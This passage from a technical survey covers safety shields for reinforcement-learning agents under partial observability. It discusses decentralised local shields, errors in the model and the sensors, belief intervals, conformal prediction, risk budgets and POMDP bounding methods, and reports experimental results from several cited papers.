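
One step of memory helped in every case, because agents that have just seen each other can move safely for a short time. On the small grid, staying safe without communication greatly reduced reward when the flashlight recharged slowly. On the large grid, local shields with memory had the highest averages, but the results for the central shield and for no shield varied widely over the ten repetitions.

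### When a local shield has no action left

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida let a designer describe safe sequences of states for the whole group. A program turns the description into a local shield for each agent. This shield tracks every situation that fits the agent's own observations and allows only actions acceptable in all of them. The method works even for two blind agents that must pass each other on a tiny grid, because both can follow the same prearranged sequence of moves.

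Yang and Yoshida compared a cautious shield with a permissive one on random grids with obstacles. The agents chose at random among the allowed actions. A shield failed when an agent had no action that its shield could guarantee to be safe.

| Grid and agents | Range of vision | Collisions, no shield | Reached targets, cautious | Reached targets, permissive | Shield failures, permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
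| 4 × 4, two agents | 2 | 72.7% | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 1 | 72.7% | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 4 × 4, two agents | 0 | 72.7% | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 × 3, three agents | 1 | 98.6% | 1.7% | 29.2% | 36.3% |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 2 | 96.9% | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 × 4, three agents | 1 | 96.9% | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed a collision in any configuration. But a robot must still act after its shield fails, and even standing still may be unsafe if another robot can move into its cell. The collision figures therefore don't show how safe the permissive shield would be in practice.

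The cautious shield never failed, even where the permissive one failed in 41% of runs, so safe local shields existed for these problems. The cautious shield often made every agent stay put, which is safe if they all do it. The permissive shield picked the largest safe set of action combinations for each situation separately. When an agent could not tell several situations apart, the sets for those situations sometimes had no action in common. Yang and Yoshida suggest using the SAT-based approach of Melcer and colleagues to choose sets that are more compatible.

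## What if the model behind the shield is incomplete or wrong?

The safety proofs apply to the model used to compute the shield. They carry over to the real environment only if the model correctly describes what can happen there, but it doesn't have to describe how often each thing happens. The shield may allow a fatal action if the model omits something possible, and it may block almost everything if the model includes too many possibilities.

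### What the model has to contain

Let T be the real transition probabilities and T′ those of the model. Carr and colleagues give one condition for each kind of specification. It has to hold for all states s and s′ and every action a:

- For a reach-avoid shield, T′(s, a, s′) > 0 exactly when T(s, a, s′) > 0. The model contains every real transition and no others.
- For an avoid-only shield, T′(s, a, s′) > 0 whenever T(s, a, s′) > 0. The model contains every real transition and may contain extra ones.

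Both theorems assume that the model has the right states, starting states and observation function. In the sentence that introduces the avoid-only theorem, Carr and colleagues reverse the condition on transitions and require every transition in the model to be real, but their formal definition is correct. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* makes the same reversal in a formula but states the condition correctly in words.

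The reach-avoid theorem holds because supports, allowed actions and paths to a goal depend only on which probabilities are positive. If the same probabilities are positive in the model and the environment, a region that is productive in one is productive in the other.

Suppose an agent with an avoid-only shield uses the model to track its support. The support contains the true state at the start. Whenever the environment moves from s to s′, the model includes that transition, so the update keeps s′ in the support. The safety proof for shields applies as before. The same argument shows that extra observations in the model don't endanger safety either.

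If the model includes a transition that the real environment lacks, the shield can lose its guarantee of reaching the goal. Suppose a robot can be in a room, outside (the goal) or in a pit. From the room, it can push the door or jump out of the window. In the model, a push may open the door, and a jump may end outside or in the pit. The reach-avoid shield allows only pushing, and in the model a robot that keeps pushing almost surely gets out. If the real door is locked, the robot avoids the pit but pushes forever without reaching the goal.

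A missing transition is more dangerous. If the model omits the pit from the possible outcomes of jumping, the shield allows the jump.

### Losing track of the true state

Under partial observability, an omission from the model can cause harm long after the step it concerns. Suppose that every move succeeds in the model of the four-cell corridor, where the robot has to dock in cell 1. In reality, the floor of cell 4 is slippery, and a move left from there fails one time in ten. The model lacks only one transition, from cell 4 to itself.

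After three moves to the left, the tracked support is {1}, so the shield allows docking. But a robot that started in cell 4 and slipped on its first move is now in cell 2, and docking there damages it. If each starting cell is equally likely, this happens in 2.5% of runs.

An error in the sensor model has the same effect. Suppose that in the model the wall sensor gives a signal only in cell 1, but the real sensor also gives a false signal in 5% of readings in cell 2. The first false signal shrinks the support to {1}, and the shield then allows the robot to dock in the wrong cell. The theorems of Carr and colleagues don't cover this error, because they assume that the observation function is correct.

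Observations can sometimes reveal that the model is wrong. With a correct model, the support always contains the true state. An observation that no state in the predicted support could produce therefore proves that the model is wrong. In the corridor without a sensor, all four cells look the same, so the robot gets no such warning.

### Learning transitions from data

Engineers can look for missing transitions by collecting data, but they may not find rare ones. A million independent samples will miss a one-in-a-million transition about 37% of the time. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that samples cannot rule out a transition unless one assumes a minimum probability for every real transition. If that minimum is 1%, the probability that 1,000 samples miss a given real transition is at most about 0.004%. The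 assumption has to come from knowledge of the system.

Their own method is for agents that see the state and may take a limited risk, so the transition probabilities matter. It samples every action in every state of a simulator and computes an interval for each transition probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, all the intervals contain the true probabilities, so every policy that obeys the shield stays within the risk limit.

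In tests on three environments, these shields met the safety threshold, while shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed it when samples were scarce. But in a slippery version of Pacman, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes at a time, averaged over three training runs, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the tests.

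This approach needs the data before learning starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the shield while the agent learns. The method assumes that the agent sees the state and that the set of possible transitions is known. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is acceptable.

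### When a sensor can make any error

Any particular mistake by a camera with a neural network is hard to rule out. If every reading is possible in every state, movement enlarges the support until it contains positions that require opposite actions.

Scarbro and Mangal found this problem in TaxiNet, a task in which an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. Their model has 16 states and 16 possible readings. A shield based on belief supports had no winning support, and 91% of runs got stuck because the shield blocked every action. The other 9% failed, which is surprising because the shield should have permitted no actions.

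Their alternative takes into account how likely each error is. It assumes that engineers know the transition probabilities exactly and have a set of sensor readings labelled with the true state. Suppose state s occurs n times in the data and produces the reading o in k of them. The method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for Z(o | s), the probability of reading o in state s:

- lower end: Beta⁻¹(α/2; k, n − k + 1)
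- upper end: Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

Here Beta⁻¹(q; x, y) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters x and y has probability q. The interval misses the true value with probability at most α. If k = 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

The probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' α values. TaxiNet has 16 × 16 = 256 intervals, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have an error probability of about 0.02%. At that level, a mistake that never occurred in 1,000 images could still have a probability of up to 0.9%.

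### From intervals of error to intervals of belief

When the model gives intervals instead of exact error rates, the same history is compatible with many beliefs. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state.

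In a small example of theirs, there are two states and the agent doesn't move between them. The probability b₁ of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent receives a reading that has a probability w₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and w₂ between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives

b₁′ = b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂).

This is smallest when b₁ and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible:

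0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538.

The opposite choices give the largest value, about 0.871, so the new interval for state 1 is [0.538, 0.871]. An agent that used the midpoint of every interval would get 0.727, with no indication of how uncertain that figure is.

With more states, the program finds each bound by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints. Bayes' rule has two nonlinear parts, a product of two uncertain numbers and a division. The program replaces the product with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, and it removes the division by a change of variables. The inequalities can make the intervals wider than necessary, but the intervals never exclude a possible belief.

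The shield builds on an ordinary shield for an agent that sees the state. In each state, the ordinary shield allows the actions that keep the agent in a safe set C with probability at least γ. For each action, the new shield adds up the probabilities of the states in which the ordinary shield allows it, and permits the action only if this sum is at least β for every belief within the bounds. If the ordinary shield allows an action only in state 1 of the example, the lowest sum is 0.538, so the new shield permits the action for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

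### What the intervals guarantee

Scarbro and Mangal prove a guarantee with two probabilities. With confidence λ, the data give intervals that all contain the true error rates. If they do, an agent that starts in C and takes only permitted actions stays in C for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H.

At each step, the ordinary shield would allow the chosen action with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives the bound. The proof also requires that an agent that has left C cannot return, which holds if failure ends the run. Otherwise, an action could get a high score because it would rescue an agent that had already failed, while endangering one that was still safe.

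The bound falls quickly with the number of steps. In the experiments γ was 1, so over the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run, β = 0.95 guarantees only a 36% probability of safety, and β = 0.9 only 12%. In simulations at these settings, between 66% and 75% of runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing a 95% probability of safety over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997.

The guarantee also depends on the deployed sensor's error rates in each state staying within the intervals estimated from the data. A new policy that visits different states doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the method estimates the error rates for each state separately. Fog that was absent from the data could push the error rates outside the intervals. Glare that lasts for several images could also invalidate the guarantee, because the belief update assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the state.

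### Tests against other shields

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four tasks. One shield used only the latest reading, one used belief supports, and one used a single belief computed from estimated error rates. The fourth used belief intervals. The fifth tracked 500 sample beliefs, which is faster than computing intervals but may miss the worst case.

All of them supervised a controller that had learned without a shield. When a shield blocked the controller's choice, it picked a permitted action at random. A run counted as stuck if the shield permitted no action. The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and stayed safe to the end, over 200 runs per entry. For each shield with an adjustable β, it shows the results for the value with the fewest failures.

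| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | Infeasible |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
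| Belief intervals | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | Infeasible | Infeasible |

In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. In Obstacle, where 50 states share three readings, belief intervals prevented about two thirds of the failures that occurred with a single belief, but left four in five runs stuck.

The advantage in TaxiNet is less certain. With belief intervals, 25.5% of runs failed at β = 0.9 but 34% failed at the stricter β = 0.95, so chance may account for differences of this size. In another TaxiNet test, the researchers chose the error rates within the intervals that caused the most failures. At the best settings, 27% of runs failed with belief intervals, compared with 29.5% with a single belief. But 19.5% of runs got stuck with intervals, compared with 0.5% with a single belief.

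Belief intervals are also slow to compute. In TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with about 9 microseconds for a single belief.

Simpler shields can do better if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. In Refuel, the shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of runs at β = 0.5, and the other 3% failed. The researchers had altered this task to hide collisions and an empty tank from the agent, so these results cannot be compared with those for the earlier version.

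### Sensors that report a set of states

Conformal prediction is another way to allow for sensor errors. It uses labelled examples held out from training to replace a classifier's single answer with a set of answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires the examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from the same source.

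*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a robot that stands in for the taxiing aircraft in a simulator. The shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the reported set. Raising the confidence level reduced failures, but it also enlarged the sets and left the robot stuck more often.

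The shield's decisions affect which images the robot sees next, so these images may not be exchangeable with the examples. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave a guarantee for the running system to future work. They suggest collecting new examples with the shield in place, rebuilding the sets, then repeating these steps. Even if the images were exchangeable, 95% confidence for each image would not mean 95% confidence for a whole run.

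Scarbro and Mangal later compared the two approaches on the simulated images. With the conformal shield at 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% confidence, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. With belief intervals, 32% of runs failed and 46% got stuck. The conformal shield uses each image on its own, so it can't use earlier images to narrow down where the robot is.

### Predicting other people's movements

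Sometimes the missing part of the model is the behaviour of other people. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, built a shield for a robot that has to cross a crowd. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps. The shield draws a circle around each prediction, with a radius that depends on how wrong recent predictions were.

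The radius C is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the last K errors, where λ is now an adjustable number, not a confidence level. It changes after every step:

λ ← λ + η(δ − m),

where δ is the tolerated rate of misses, η is a small learning rate, and m is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers λ, which tends to enlarge later circles, and a correct prediction raises it slightly. In the researchers' worked example, K is 30 and λ is about 0.05, so the radius is simply the largest of the last 30 errors.

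The shield treats every position inside a circle, or within a safety margin around it, as a bad state. It then works backwards through the three steps to find the belief supports from which the robot can avoid every bad state. The planner, a version of POMCP, cuts off simulated branches that leave these supports.

Sheng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the robot keeps a safe distance from pedestrians in an average of at least 1 − δ of time steps. They assume nothing about how pedestrians move, but they do assume that the robot sees every pedestrian's current position exactly and that its particles represent its belief accurately. With δ = 0.05, a robot could be too close to someone in 5 of every 100 steps and still meet the guarantee.

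They tested the method on recorded pedestrian movements, with 100 runs for each entry. These are the results for the largest crowd at each of three sites:

| Site and number of pedestrians | Safe time, no shield | Safe time, shield without circles | Safe time, full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC, 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

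The shield without circles treated the predictions as correct and missed the 95% target at two of the three sites, while the full shield met it at all three. At the most crowded site, the robot's average journey rose from 39.6 seconds without a shield to 74.3 seconds with the full shield. Avoiding the predicted positions accounted for most of this increase, since the average was already 65.7 seconds with the shield without circles.

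## What can a shield guarantee when some risk is unavoidable?

In the two-door tiger problem, a zero-risk shield never lets the agent open a door, but a shield that tolerates a 1% risk per opening eventually does. After the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than the other, the tiger is behind the quieter door with probability about 3%, so the shield blocks opening it. With a difference of three, the probability falls to about 0.55% and the shield allows it. The agent reaches that point after 4.2 sounds on average.

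### What a tolerance gives up

Unlike a zero-risk shield, a shield with a tolerance requires accurate probabilities for transitions and observations. Suppose its model assumes that listening is 85% accurate when it is really 65% accurate. The shield still allows an opening at a difference of three, but the true risk is then 13.5%. With the correct accuracy, it would not allow an opening until the difference reached eight.

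Small risks also add up. If the risks are independent, an agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the version of the tiger problem that resets after each opening, an agent that always opens a door at a difference of three has a 42% chance of meeting the tiger at least once in 100 openings.

There is also no longer a single best shield. Junges and colleagues note that a maximal winning region exists for requirements with probability one or zero, but not for limits in between. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result about shields. In a simplified version of its example, a coin flip sends a robot left or right. On either side it can stop safely or drive off a cliff, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that drives off the cliff only on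 the left meets the limit, as does one that drives off only on the right. Combining the two gives a policy that drives off on both sides, so it always crashes.

A shield on the left-hand side observes the action the robot has chosen there, but not the action the robot would have chosen on the right. If the shield blocks the fatal action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it allows the action, it has to block the corresponding action on the right, which interferes with the other policy. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has this problem. The robot always observes its state, so partial observability is not the cause.

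### Limits on single actions

Probabilistic shields for agents that see the state date back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), an early version of work that Nils Jansen and colleagues published in 2020. Their δ-shield compares the lowest risk the agent can achieve from its current state with the lowest risk it could achieve after the proposed action. It allows the action if δ times the second risk is no more than the first. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. The researchers computed such shields with the model checker Storm and tested them on PAC-MAN.

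An example from Heck and colleagues shows why this rule does not limit the total risk. An agent passes three hazards in a row. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or a shortcut with a 10% risk of failure, and the third carries an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one shortcut gives a total risk of 19%, and taking both gives 27.1%. At each of the first two hazards, the shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from that point on from 10% to 19%, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. To keep the total risk within 20%, the shield should allow the second shortcut only if the agent skipped the first. The shield therefore has to remember the agent's earlier choice, even though the agent sees its state.

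If the lowest achievable risk is zero, a δ-shield allows only zero-risk actions, whatever δ is. An additive variant avoids this by limiting the increase in risk instead of the ratio, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on total risk either.

### Fixing a horizon

A shield can guarantee a limit on total risk by fixing the number of steps in advance. To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 steps, it can limit the risk of each step to about 0.01%, given everything that has happened so far. The proof multiplies the 100 survival probabilities, so the guarantee does not cover later steps.

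To limit total risk, a shield's horizon must stay fixed instead of moving forward with the agent. The drone shields of Könighofer and colleagues, described earlier, allowed an action if the lowest achievable risk over the next 20 steps was at most 3%. But they recalculated this risk at every step, so an agent could take a 3% risk repeatedly. If it did so 20 times, its total risk would be about 46%.

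Equal shares are also wasteful. In the tiger problem, a limit of 0.01% per step would make the agent wait to open a door until it had heard six more sounds from one side than the other. Listening carries no risk, so most of the allowance would go unused.

### A risk budget

An agent can instead carry a budget and spend it where it is most useful. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the agent's state, which is the risk it may still take. At the start, q equals the limit p for the whole run. With each action a, the agent also chooses a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

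- Σ T(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, where the sum runs over all next states s′. On average, the new budgets do not exceed the old one.
- q(s′) ≥ u(s′), where u(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′. For an unsafe state, u(s′) = 1.

The second condition ensures that the agent never reaches a state with a budget too small for even its safest policy. Induction on the number of steps shows that the risk of ever failing is at most p. If the risk over the next n steps is at most q(s′) from each next state s′, then the risk over n + 1 steps is at most the average of these budgets, which is at most q. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds over an unlimited run.

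An agent facing the three hazards with a budget of 20% may take the first shortcut. The shortcut fails with probability 0.1, and failure uses a budget of 1, so the budget q′ after success must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, which gives q′ ≤ 11.1%. The second shortcut requires 19%, so the shield blocks it. An agent that skips the first shortcut still has its 20% and may take the second.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if u is exact, the best policy under this shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. If u is nearly exact, little reward is lost, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. But u must not be lower than the true risk. Ordinary value iteration starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so its values are unsafe to use if it is stopped early. The researchers used interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound.

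The shield was tested on six simulated tasks, including a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The risk limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agents stayed within them during and after training. They learned a little more slowly than unshielded agents in most tasks, and much more slowly in two where the obvious route led through lava. Two standard methods that treat safety as a constraint on learning also seemed to respect the limits, but neither earned good rewards in every task.

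The guarantee applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes may fail in about 50 of them.

### Spending the budget on doors

The theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues covers agents that see the state, but the same induction works if beliefs replace states and the agent chooses a budget for each possible observation. In the tiger problem, the bound u is easy to find. Listening forever is safe, so u is zero for every belief until a door opens.

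Suppose the game ends when a door opens and the risk budget is 1%. An agent that always waits for a difference of three uses only 0.55%. It can use the rest by opening a door as soon as the difference reaches two in 18% of games and waiting for three in the others, which brings its total risk to 0.18 × 3.02% + 0.82 × 0.55%, or just under 1%. A 1% limit on each opening would never allow the agent to open a door at a difference of two, where the risk is 3.02%.

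If the game resets after each opening, a budget can cover an endless run. For example, the agent may accept a risk of 0.5% at the first opening, 0.25% at the second, and half the previous risk at each later opening. It then needs a difference of four sounds for the first opening and seven for the tenth, and its risk of ever meeting the tiger stays below 1%.

### Choosing which risks to allow

In the cliff example, a shield could permit the fatal action on the left or on the right, but not both. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without breaking the limit. Saturated shields always exist, and there are usually many.

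Two simpler shields make opposite assumptions about the paths the agent did not take. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the path taken and assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all the others. It never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it allows the fatal action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it allowed no more than a zero-risk shield did.

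Heck and colleagues build toward a saturated shield gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through choices the agent has proposed. They add a choice if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield still meets the limit. The offline version takes the choices from a log, and the online version collects them while the agent acts. The online shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could approve the fatal action on whichever side the robot was on, and the robot would always crash.

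The table gives results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. In the shield columns, the first number is the risk and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield is the additive variant.

| Task and risk limit | Risk without shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10.0% / 20% | 10.0% / 20% |
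| Slippery corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 94% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5.0% / 85% |
| Drone, small grid, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 54% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Drone, large grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20.0% / 74% |

In power management, the δ-shield blocked nothing and the risk was nearly ten times the limit. On the large drone grid, it allowed more choices at a lower risk than the shields with proven guarantees, but its construction does not ensure this.

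The online and offline shields store decisions for particular histories, so they can need a lot of data. For an agent that moved at random on the small drone grid, they allowed barely more choices than the zero-risk shield did. A version that ignored the history allowed 81% of choices there, compared with 72%, and still met the 20% limit. In other tasks, ignoring the history made the shield much stricter.

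### Which way an estimate has to err

Under partial observability, a shield with a risk budget needs the lowest achievable risk R(b) for each belief b it encounters. There are infinitely many beliefs, so in practice the shield has to use an estimate. An estimate that is too low can let the agent exceed its risk limit, while one that is too high only makes the shield block more than necessary, as a winning region smaller than the maximal one does.

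*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) points out that discounting understates the probability of reaching a bad state after many steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crash that is certain to happen at step 100 counts as a risk of 0.6%.

Belief discretisation replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid. If a belief b is not on the grid, the method writes it as a weighted average of grid beliefs, b = Σ wᵢbᵢ, and treats reaching b as moving to each bᵢ with probability wᵢ. The result is a finite MDP that a model checker can solve.

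The lottery gives the agent information that it would not really have. Suppose that the agent must open a door at once, with a 50:50 belief, and that the grid contains only the beliefs "certainly left" and "certainly right". The lottery puts the agent in one of these two beliefs, so the agent knows which door to open and the computed risk is zero, although the true risk is 50%. A finer grid reduces the error, but any error that remains understates the lowest achievable risk, so a shield that relied on discretisation to compute R(b) could be unsafe.

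Discretisation errs on the safe side when the question is instead how high the risk can get under the worst possible policy. The extra information can only increase this risk, so the computed value may be too high but not too low. Bork and colleagues give an example with nine states in which a policy that has access to the state can reach the bad state with certainty. Policies that have access only to the observations can do so with a probability of at least 65% but less than 70%. One could use the same calculation to check a finished shield by removing the blocked actions from the model and bounding the highest remaining risk. If the bound is below the limit, every agent that obeys the shield stays within the limit.

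### Cut-offs and clipping

*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) gives estimates that err in the other direction, as lower bounds on the best expected reward. If entering a bad state has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the best expected reward is −R(b), so negating a lower bound on the reward gives an upper bound on the risk.

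The simpler method is a cut-off, in which the program explores the possible beliefs up to some point and then assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy. The risk of this policy is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, because the agent could use the policy. If the policy is easy to analyse, its risk at a belief is a weighted average of its risks from the states in that belief.

Belief clipping helps when a belief keeps changing slightly without ever settling. It removes a small amount of probability c(s) from some states and rescales the rest to give a simpler belief b̃. If Δ is the total amount removed, then

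b(s) = (1 − Δ) · b̃(s) + c(s).

In terms of risk, the bound is

R(b) ≤ (1 − Δ) · R(b̃) + Σ c(s) · M(s),

where M(s) is the highest risk from state s under any policy, including policies that see the state. To see why this holds, let the agent follow the best policy for b̃. With probability 1 − Δ, the true state is distributed as b̃ says. Otherwise, the formula assumes the worst.

After three sounds from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right is 0.55%. Clipping removes this possibility and leaves the belief that the tiger is certainly on the left, under which opening the right-hand door has no risk. The bound is therefore 0.9945 × 0 + 0.0055 × 1, or 0.55%, which equals the actual risk of opening that door now. Discretisation with the two-belief grid would give a risk of zero.

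There are generally many candidates for b̃, and the program solves an optimisation problem to find the one that requires removing the least probability.

Bork and colleagues added both methods to Storm and compared the results with upper bounds from discretisation. In a refuelling problem with 208 states, cut-offs proved in under a second that some policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.67, while the upper bound was 0.69. The bounds were further apart in a drone problem with 1,226 states, at 0.79 and 0.94. Clipping was most useful in a grid problem with 17 states, where it gave a lower bound of 0.93, compared with only 0.21 from the model checker PRISM. The upper bound was 0.98. On several larger problems, clipping ran out of time at finer settings.

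Fijalkow and colleagues note that such bounds need not converge to the true value of a reachability problem, even with more computation. For safety alone, the algorithm described earlier does converge. A shield can use that algorithm's upper bound on the risk at any time, but not its lower bound.

### Proofs and measured results

The methods differ in what they prove, even where they look alike in use:

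| Method | What the agent sees | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | State | No limit on total risk |
| Optimistic shield | State | Choices on the current path fit some policy that meets the limit |
| Risk budget | State | Total risk of each episode |
| Online, offline and saturated shields | State | Total risk of each episode |
| Cut-offs and clipping | Observations | Some policy has at most the computed risk |
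| Belief intervals | Sensor readings | Safety over H steps, with a chosen confidence in the data |
| Single belief or sampled beliefs | Sensor readings | Nothing |
| Conformal shield | Sets of possible states | Nothing about a whole run |

The shield with belief intervals, which Scarbro and Mangal published in 2026, is the only one in the table that handles partial observability and has a proof covering every agent that obeys it. Its guarantee weakens with every step. In Obstacle, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 28% probability of safety over 25 steps. In simulations, 92% of runs avoided failure even with sensor error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, but most of these runs got stuck, which does not count as a failure.

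Methods without a proven guarantee can complete more runs. In the taxiing task with simulated camera images, the single-belief shield safely completed 38% of runs at its best setting, more than either the conformal shield or the shield with belief intervals at their best settings.
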